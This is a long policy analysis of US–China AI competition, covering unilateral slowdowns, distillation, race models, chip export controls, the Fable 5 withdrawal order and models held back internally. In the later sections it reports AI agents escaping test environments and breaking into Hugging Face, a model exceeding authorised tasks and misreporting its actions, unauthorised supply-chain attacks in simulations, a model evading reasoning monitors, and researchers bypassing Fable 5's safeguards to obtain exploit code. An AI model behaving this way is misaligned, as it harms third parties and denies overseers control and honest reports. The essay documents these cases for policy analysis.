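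Parrack also argues that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left over to run AI systems in its economy and armed forces. Equal capability would then be less dangerous than the word "race" suggests. The argument fails if a slightly better model gives its owner a decisive advantage, because extra copies of the weaker model would not make up for it.

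### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

The Institute for Progress estimated that China should trail by 13 months on compute alone, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. By the same relationship between compute and time, that gain is equivalent to having four times as many chips.

Distillation saves so much because the leader has already done the expensive work. According to Hindustan Times, American companies have used almost all the text on the internet and now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. A follower can train its model to imitate the successful attempts without running the failed ones. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics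 test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

The institute based its estimate partly on experiments of this kind, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence is scarce. In its experiment, DeepSeek used its own larger model to teach a small one. A Chinese company building a frontier model from Claude's answers has a harder task because it cannot see everything Claude did. Saif Khan, a researcher, also told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. But he has written for the Institute for Progress, so his estimate may not be independent of the institute's.

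Distillation is one form of drafting, ChinaTalk's term, borrowed from cycling, for all the ways a follower progresses more easily because a leader went first. Chinese labs can buy specialised training data and practice environments months after American labs, at a much lower price. They can copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and spies can steal secrets or whole models. Even limited public information helps. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. ChinaTalk therefore thinks drafting shortens China's lag by somewhat more than 6.5 months, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

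These estimates describe how much of a gap drafting closes, while *d* describes how the rival's speed would respond if the leader slowed, so they do not give *d* directly. If drafting always closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist, *d* is 0.5. If it gives the follower a fixed boost of 6.5 months, the follower keeps its full speed until it reaches the leader, so *d* is close to zero until then. In both cases, the follower draws ahead only after its own work has made up the whole 13 months, because copying can bring it level with the leader but no further.

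As a rough check, Parrack estimates that an American lab would do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one at equal capability. A Chinese lab working alone would then progress at about 53% of American speed. Yet the gap has not grown steadily, so something else must supply the other 47%, and drafting is the obvious candidate. That puts *d* close to 0.5, but the evidence is weak because Parrack's figure is a guess and Chinese engineers may use their chips better. ChinaTalk doubts that better chip use is the explanation, since labs with more chips can run more experiments and useful Chinese inventions spread to American labs too.

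Some dependence on American products does not count towards *d*. tilmanr and Schaeffer include smuggled chips among China's "US-derived" capabilities, but slowing American research would not reduce the supply of those chips.

Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new measures against distillation had cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points to one that already exists. Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the code and the steps the model takes, and a rival can train on those. Chinese labs seem to have drawn most heavily on other companies' models for this kind of work. Writing software is also the skill a model would need to help build its successor.

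Stopping distillation would increase the lead but reduce *d*. Anthropic argues that stopping it and closing the gaps in export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A government planning a slowdown could not assume both that lead and a *d* of 0.5, because most of the dependence would be gone. It would still be better off without distillation, since a six-month delay would leave it seven months of a 13-month lead, compared with about 3.5 months of a 6.5-month lead if distillation continued.

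### The dispute over slowing down alone

US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that it would let China catch up and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they build but thought it important to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours.

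Their position is most persuasive if *d* is close to zero and the first country to reach some capability gains a lasting advantage. A country with a six-month lead would then lose it by delaying for a year, and nobody knows in advance which month will be decisive. But the same administration has approved large sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. If every month matters, so do the months of lead lost by selling chips, and officials could protect the lead by selling fewer of them.

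Amodei accepts the same limit but draws a different conclusion. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He proposed making the lead as large as possible, through export controls and action against distillation, and then using it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might refuse to slow down.

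Amodei also wrote that even an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. It would be difficult for the United States to gain that time alone. Under the formula, with a seven-month lead, it could delay by 12 months without falling behind only if *d* were at least 0.42, and by 24 months only if *d* were at least 0.71. The estimates of drafting make a value of 0.42 plausible but do not support 0.71.

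The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks even two years would be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

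ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without waiting for a deal. Lifland and ChinaTalk disagree more about how much time safety requires than about the size of the lead. If a few months of extra testing would prevent most of the danger, the United States could probably take that time alone without losing its lead. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model may help develop its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. If safety takes five years, a unilateral slowdown could not last long enough under any published estimate of the lead or of *d*.

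Companies could also keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing their models. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would miss out on about six months of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay about the same or even grow. But comparisons based on release dates would show the American lead almost disappearing, which could alarm officials needlessly. Because this kind of delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, it helps more with the misuse of public models than with the danger that a developer loses control of its own systems.

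A slower pace might delay progress less than the formula assumes. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. If careful development avoids such setbacks, it would make up for some of the delay. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise hand China much of the lead overnight. Nobody has estimated either effect, and both depend on companies using the extra time for safety and security.

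In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less certain that pacing is worthwhile. They worry that governments would regulate badly, and they don't want any measure to put careful labs and countries at a systematic disadvantage. They would first extend the lead over China and define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. They would push developers to move resources into safer work only if the developers crossed that point.

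The displacement argument also assumes that the rival is less careful, but the evidence for this is mixed. Chinese labs appear to release models sooner after finishing them, and Anthropic, their competitor, accuses them of releasing near-frontier models without safeguards against misuse. But the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. These incidents may be more visible because American companies disclose more, but they still make it hard to assume that the leader is more careful.

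### Beijing's response and the size of a sufficient lead

The Chinese government has not offered to slow down. It described the American calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Chinese experts who spoke to Qi saw both sides of the American debate as trying to preserve US dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it continues. Zhou Mi, of a research academy on international trade, blamed zero-sum thinking but called for major economies to coordinate.

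Global Times selects its experts, so their agreement is not evidence of what Chinese officials privately think. But their suspicion reveals a difficulty in Amodei's plan to combine cooperation with stricter export controls. The controls that give the United States room to slow down also give China a reason to see the slowdown as a trick. The two governments have agreed on an incident-reporting hotline, which Amodei welcomes, but it does not limit what either country builds.

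Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would persuade Washington to slow down. When she asked people there how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Chinese models have remained months behind American ones, yet many Americans believe that China is catching up or winning. Qian attributes this partly to people citing China's other supposed advantages whenever the benchmarks look reassuring.

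Qian examines several of China's supposed advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into frontier models. Some well-known Chinese researchers have returned home, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and both countries train largely on the same internet. Qian concludes that none of these would change who leads at the frontier during a period of pacing.

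Some American concerns do not depend on who has the most advanced models. In written testimony to a congressional committee on China, Chan described national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and public services, alongside military uses. A country could lead in such applications with slightly weaker models. But pacing, as Parrack defines it, limits research and lets companies keep deploying their existing models, so it need not slow American adoption.

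Qian's evidence about Washington is mostly anecdotal, and officials could prove her wrong by stating the smallest lead they would accept. If that minimum is *M* months, the longest acceptable delay is (*G* − *M*)/(1 − *d*). With a lead *G* of seven months, a minimum of three and *d* = 0.5, that is eight months. A government that refuses to choose *M* can reject every slowdown, however large its lead becomes, which is what Qian fears.

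### How a race affects safety

A shrinking lead can be dangerous even if the rival never overtakes, because the leader may abandon precautions to stay in front. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

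A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The risk is worth taking if the leader is very cautious and the second team hates to lose. The second team is indifferent about taking it when the leader's safety level equals Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose that level, up to a maximum of 1, without giving its rival a reason to cut safety.

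With enmity *e* = 1 and a lead of Δ = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If enmity then falls to 0.5, the chance returns to 50%. A larger lead and lower enmity are therefore substitutes in this model. A policy that doubles both the lead and enmity leaves the risk unchanged, which is a reason to care how China interprets export controls.

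Knowing how rivals are doing can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, so most of the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.
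- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/*e*. Two strong teams that discover they are almost level will then both cut corners.

Setting *µ* = 2, so that capability varies twice as much as safety, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
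| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are not forecasts. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability and enmity are both low.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines races in which the team with the best score is more likely, but not certain, to win. Teams that learn about their rivals compete less if they find they are far apart and harder if they find they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory, and otherwise it reduces the risk. The danger also grows when the loser has more influence on overall safety, because each team then bears less responsibility for its own precautions.

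Both models leave out drafting, and neither lets a country slow down for a while and then speed up. They also consider only information about capability. If outside evaluators told each country how careful the other was being, but not how capable it was, they could build trust without starting the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

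## Substitutes built by those who are denied access

Restrictions that keep a rival short of chips or models also give it a reason to build its own. Before the US controls, a Chinese company choosing AI chips had little reason to buy Huawei's, because Nvidia's were faster and most AI software already ran on them. Once the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, Huawei gained customers it could not have won on quality. Those customers help pay for Huawei's next design and find faults in its software, and its manufacturers improve with practice. If Huawei's chips become good enough that customers would not switch back, the United States will have lost both the sales and the power to threaten to cut off supply.

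Under this argument, the leakage rate starts low and rises as the substitute improves. It may also stay high after the restriction ends, because the new supplier keeps its factories and customers. A control can therefore work for several years and then fail.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted, Hindustan Times reported that November. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 chips would perform one quadrillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, a common setting for AI. Nvidia lists about two quadrillion for its H200 and 4.5 quadrillion for the newer B200. If the 750,000 chips are all Ascend 950s, their combined raw speed equals that of roughly 375,000 H200s.

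Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them, and says its biggest clusters approach the performance of leading American hardware. But one of China's largest data centres, a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei has installed many of its chips, has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States.

The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory also hold Huawei back. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, and they cannot make enough fast memory. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips used Chinese-made memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower alternatives. The November 2026 rules also stopped Chinese companies from having foreign factories make chips they had designed themselves. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved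 exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences.

DeepSeek is now attempting the hardest test of Huawei's Ascend chips, which is training a frontier model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's for training after technical problems. By November 2026 it was training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. That month it also began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free computing power for training. A successful V5 would show that Chinese chips can support a frontier-scale training run, but not that China can make enough of them for everyone else.

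Z.ai (also called Zhipu) may already have trained a large model this way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* says the company "purportedly" trained GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. But one of Reuters' sources said the rule on foreign data centres might delay Zhipu's next model, which should not happen if the company no longer needed Nvidia hardware. Paul Triolo, the consultant, told Lin that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

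A rough calculation shows how long it might take to produce enough chips. In the six months to May 2026, exporters asked Washington for permission to ship 3.4 million chips of the H200's class to China. If that represents one year's demand, it is about nine times the 375,000 H200-equivalents in Huawei's plan. The time to close a gap of that size depends on how fast output and demand grow:

| Yearly growth in Huawei's output | Time to meet demand if demand stays constant | Time if demand grows 50% a year |
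|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 years | Never |
| 100% | 3.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 200% | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |

Output here means total computing power, so better chips count as growth. The calculation leaves out older Ascend chips and other Chinese suppliers, and exporters may have asked for more than their customers needed. Accounting for either would shorten the times, but shortages of memory and machinery could lengthen them.

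### The H200 chips that Beijing discouraged

In December 2025, the Trump administration tried to slow this substitution by approving the sale of a better chip, Nvidia's H200, to China. Officials had apparently concluded that managed sales could weaken China's push for independence while the newest chips stayed out of reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best but could still train modern models.

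The Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, or about 26%. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. If the approved chips had all arrived, they would have supplied more than twice the computing power of Huawei's planned output.

Very few of the AI chips that the US approved for sale to China were delivered. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten Chinese companies had clearance by May 2026 but Nvidia had delivered nothing to them, and that in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the records Congress published in November still marked the large orders as "not shipped". Nvidia has since stopped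 shipping the H200 to China.

American licence conditions explain some of the shortfall, but Beijing also told its AI companies to hold off on buying American chips to protect its own chip industry. Chinese regulators had earlier considered allowing imports only for companies that also bought Chinese chips. So China's government helped protect Huawei's market, and lifting the American restriction did not restore competition.

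This weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent, but it does not show whether the controls caused the problem. Beijing might have been less willing to turn Nvidia away in 2022, when Huawei had less to offer. If so, the controls gave Huawei the early customers it needed, and Washington reversed course too late. The size of the orders suggests that Chinese companies, as opposed to their government, would still have bought many American chips.

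Losing sales to China also costs Nvidia less than it looks while chips are scarce. 80,000 Hours points out that Amazon expects to be short of computing power through 2027, so another customer will usually buy a chip that China does not. The lost revenue would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

### Whether China would have built its own chips anyway

China began trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It created a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan (more than $20 billion) in its first phase, and launched its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States blacklisted the company in May 2019. The Five-Year Plans beginning in 2016 and 2021 made technological self-reliance a national priority.

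Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that China's leaders had already decided to steal the technology, build it, or both. If he is right, selling more chips would not have stopped the programme, but the controls may still have sped it up. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter access could lead Chinese technology companies to take chip development more seriously, though she does not expect quick results. A government can fund a chip factory for years without persuading private companies to use its products, but the controls gave those companies a reason to try them.

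Econometric studies have found more evidence of separation between the US and China than of faster Chinese invention. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications before and after US technology restrictions, in fields the restrictions affected and fields they didn't. American applications in China fell by 12–40% relative to the unaffected fields, while applications there by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. Chinese companies did file fewer patents abroad, possibly because a shrinking American market gave them less reason to. Patent counts don't measure whether Chinese chips improved, but these results don't suggest that the restrictions crippled Chinese research at home.

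Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks of open-source software projects in the weeks around major US restrictions. A fork is a copy of a project's code that a developer makes in order to work on it. Forks of Chinese-linked language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was greatest around controls on computing power. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models.

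Those findings fit the idea that the controls encouraged openness and efficiency, but they don't prove it. Other things changed too, including the arrival of ChatGPT weeks after the first controls, and China had promoted open-source AI before the controls began. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) covers a longer period, tracing 6.7 million Chinese patents to the research they probably drew on. A long-term trend towards Chinese sources would support the substitution argument only if it accelerated after the controls.

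Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites two conflicting studies of how restrictions affect suppliers, both from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to one, Chinese companies were redesigning products to avoid American parts, which would reduce the revenue American companies spend on research. The other found no negative effect on innovation across 30 firms. Both studies were published in 2024, too early to measure effects that take a decade to appear.

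### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government applied an export control to finished AI models. It was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic described the events in two statements, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

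- **June 9.** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.
- **June 12.** At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic receives a directive to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It cannot check users' nationality in real time, so it disables both models for everyone.
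- **June 26.** The government allows a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **June 30.** The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models.
- **July 1.** Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and said that less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained an additional filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also caused the model to refuse harmless requests more often.

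Anthropic wanted to make its product available again, so its account needs independent support. If that account is accurate, the order removed very little of the danger that prompted it, because anyone who wanted help with those vulnerabilities could use another model the same day. The leakage rate for that specific ability would then be close to 100%. The order would have done more to limit abilities that only Mythos 5 had, but Anthropic said the reported technique exposed none of them.

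### Whether rival releases were responses

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that three announcements by foreign developers in the days after the order were responses to it, not a coincidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana AI then launched Fugu Ultra.

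Z.ai cannot have built GLM-5.2 in response to the order, because a model with 753 billion parameters takes months to prepare and train. Z.ai may have chosen the release date because of the order, however. It gave subscribers access on a Saturday and did not publish the weights until June 16, as Willison (2026) confirms in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls a weekend launch unusual and suggests it was opportunistic, but links it to researchers' existing anger at Anthropic over hidden safeguards that affected their work. Z.ai's description of the model, on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, promises "no regional limits", which would appeal to customers who had just lost access.

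Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* links the product to the controls on Fable and Mythos, promising frontier performance "without the risk of export controls". But close to 500 people had already tested the product, which drew on research the company had presented earlier. Fugu also divides tasks among other companies' models, so it would lose some of them if the US government restricted several American models at once. It therefore offers less independence than the promise suggests. Rio adapted an existing model, which takes much less time than training one from scratch, but nobody has shown that the city began after June 12.

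The order therefore affected how these companies sold their products, and possibly when. It created no new competitor in 18 days. A longer ban could have had a larger effect by giving customers time to rewrite their software for another supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that foreign governments learned from the order not to depend on American models. That is plausible, but their examples of national models built on Qwen, in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, show that such alternatives were already possible and don't prove that the order changed anyone's plans.

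### How many people use Chinese open-weight models

The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a Chinese share of about 61% among its most popular models in 2026. The trend began well before the June order:

| Period | Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter | What the share covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
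| Late 2024 | 1.2% | Open-weight models, as a share of all tokens | ARY News |
| 2025 | 13% on average, with a peak of nearly 30% | Same | ARY News |
| April 2025 | 15% | Nine largest developers | CodeSOTA |
| April 2026 | 52% | Nine largest developers | CodeSOTA |
| Mid-2026 | About 61% | Most popular models | Graylin and Rosenwasser |

The first figures come from Aubakirova's *State of AI*, OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens. ARY News summarises it in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) used the service's weekly rankings. According to the consultancy Sinolytics, Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026. That was four months before Washington withdrew Fable 5.

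Price explains much of the growth. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sinolytics also found that free offers had temporarily inflated the volume. The Chinese models gained share in a growing market rather than simply taking existing customers. CodeSOTA found that total traffic grew 11.1-fold in the year to April 2026, so the other developers handled about six times as many tokens as before, even though their share fell from 85% to 48%.

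Token counts are a poor measure of money or influence. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half the spending. Customers therefore paid about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for others, on average. OpenRouter's data covers only requests sent through its own service, so it leaves out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

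Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open models at similar rates, but that American patents hardly mentioned them. They suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from disclosing their use, so patents probably understate it. This makes it hard to know how much American businesses would lose if the government banned these models.

### The dispute over banning Chinese models

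Supporters of a ban can argue that it makes little sense to withdraw an American model over a bypassed safeguard while a similarly capable foreign one is free to download. The founder of Z.ai predicted that open-weight models would match Fable's capabilities before the first quarter of 2027. American lawmakers have opened a review of Chinese models, according to Sinolytics. A ban could also send American customers back to American developers.

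Interconnects also raises concerns about an open model with Mythos's cyber abilities but opposes banning open models now. It warns that a ban could leave one or two companies in control of systems ten or a hundred times better than today's. A ban would also have limited reach because people outside the United States could keep using the models and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The effect of a ban depends on which users it is meant to stop. American companies would probably obey, because they have lawyers and customers to answer to, and cloud providers would remove the models from their services. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has no such reason to comply. If most harmful users kept their copies while most harmless ones gave theirs up, the ban would reduce total use much more than harm.

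Some American companies and officials would rather compete with Chinese suppliers. Nvidia and other companies have called for widely used American open models, and the US Department of Energy has started an initiative to develop open models for science. Such models would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but not the danger from models that anyone can modify.

### Encryption in the 1990s

American export rules once treated strong encryption as a weapon. For most of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours by trying possible values on a network of computers.

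Foreign programmers did not face that limit. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in "Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations". That was about 23% more than the 656 found in a survey 18 months earlier, in December 1997. At least 167 of the products used strong encryption, and the researchers judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones.

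Thawte, which Mark Shuttleworth founded in South Africa in 1995, was one of the companies that benefited from American limits on exporting encryption. It first developed a secure web server that was free of those limits, then moved into certificates that prove a website's identity. In December 1999, the American company VeriSign agreed to buy it for $575 million. The following month, the US government allowed companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a review.

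Substitutes appeared quickly because encryption needs no scarce machinery. The main methods were public, and a small team could turn them into a product within months. Anyone determined to get strong encryption could, although many ordinary users kept the weak version that came with their American software.

The surveys counted products instead of sales, so they don't show how much business American companies lost. The internet was also creating demand for encryption everywhere, and many foreign products would have appeared even without the controls. In 2016, long after Washington had relaxed the controls, Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar found 546 foreign encryption products. Their methods differed from those of the 1999 survey, but their count suggests that foreign suppliers did not need the American limits to survive.

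### Satellites after 1999

Substitutes for American satellites took longer to develop. Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the controlled munitions list in March 1999, after American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches. American manufacturers then needed arms-export approval to sell satellites or parts abroad, even to allies, and effectively could not launch their satellites on Chinese rockets.

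Ryan Zelnio wrote in The Space Review in 2006 that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing averaged 83% before 1999 and had since fallen to 50%. The drop was smaller in industry figures based on revenue, from roughly 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s. The French company Alcatel roughly doubled its share of large communications satellites to over 20% between 1998 and 2004, partly by offering models without controlled American parts.

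How much of this the rules caused is disputed. American companies' share had risen just before the change because they built two large satellite networks, Iridium and Globalstar, in the late 1990s. Demand then collapsed with the telecommunications industry, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. In a government survey, American space companies blamed the rules for lost foreign sales of roughly $600 million a year between 2003 and 2006, only about 1% of their revenue. The companies estimated these losses themselves and had reason to make them look large.

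The first satellite that Alcatel sold as free of controlled American parts, Apstar 6, flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, six years after the rule took effect. The substitution was still incomplete, because controlled components from Aeroflex, an American supplier that the State Department penalised in 2013, had ended up in such satellites. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, said its suppliers had misclassified the parts. It stopped offering the product, but had already sold satellites to customers who wanted Chinese launches.

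Substitutes for restricted chips should take longer to develop than those for encryption or satellites. Europe already had experienced satellite manufacturers in 1999, and Washington was not trying to deny them machine tools. China has to develop chip designs, memory and manufacturing equipment at the same time, while the United States and its allies restrict all of them. More than seven years after Washington blacklisted Huawei, the company still could not meet Chinese demand for chips. But the satellite case shows that a substitute can win customers well before it is free of foreign parts.

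## What regulators and researchers stop seeing

A restriction can make AI development harder to observe even when very little of it moves. This loss is the term *V* in the accounting of net benefit, and it can arise in three ways:

- Development may move to someone with no duty to report it. A covert training site or a rival government's laboratory sends no incident reports to foreign regulators and admits no outside testers, so the first warning may be an accident.
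- A developer may keep a capable model for its own staff because the rules apply only when it releases one. Outside researchers then cannot test the model, and they will think the frontier is further back than it is.
- A developer may publish less because disclosure could bring a lawsuit or a ban. Researchers can still test the model, but they lose its methods and candid accounts of what went wrong.

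### Models that companies held back in 2026

At least one American measure does depend on release. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government new models 30 days before their general release, the Center for AI Safety reports. The request doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Later that month, after the administration's clash with Anthropic over Fable 5, OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, according to The Information. But Anthropic had already limited Mythos to selected partners in April, before the government stepped in.

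The best-documented internal model is Anthropic's Model 2. In August the company disclosed that its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work, and that there were no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Outsiders learned that the model existed, roughly how good it was and what staff used it for, but they could not check any of this. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It still concluded that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

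In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported its own actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Much of this account came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute had published its own findings on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In its simulations, that model was more likely than two predecessors to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on.

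Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. That statement does not cover the standard a model must meet before OpenAI's own staff can use it.

Outsiders soon had a successor they could test. On November 17, seven weeks after news of the shelving, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes GPT-6.2 Astra's tests and safeguards and has a section on internal use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The word "released" leaves open the possibility that staff had already been using an unreleased model above the threshold.

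By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model, so the delays limited its own use as well as the public's.

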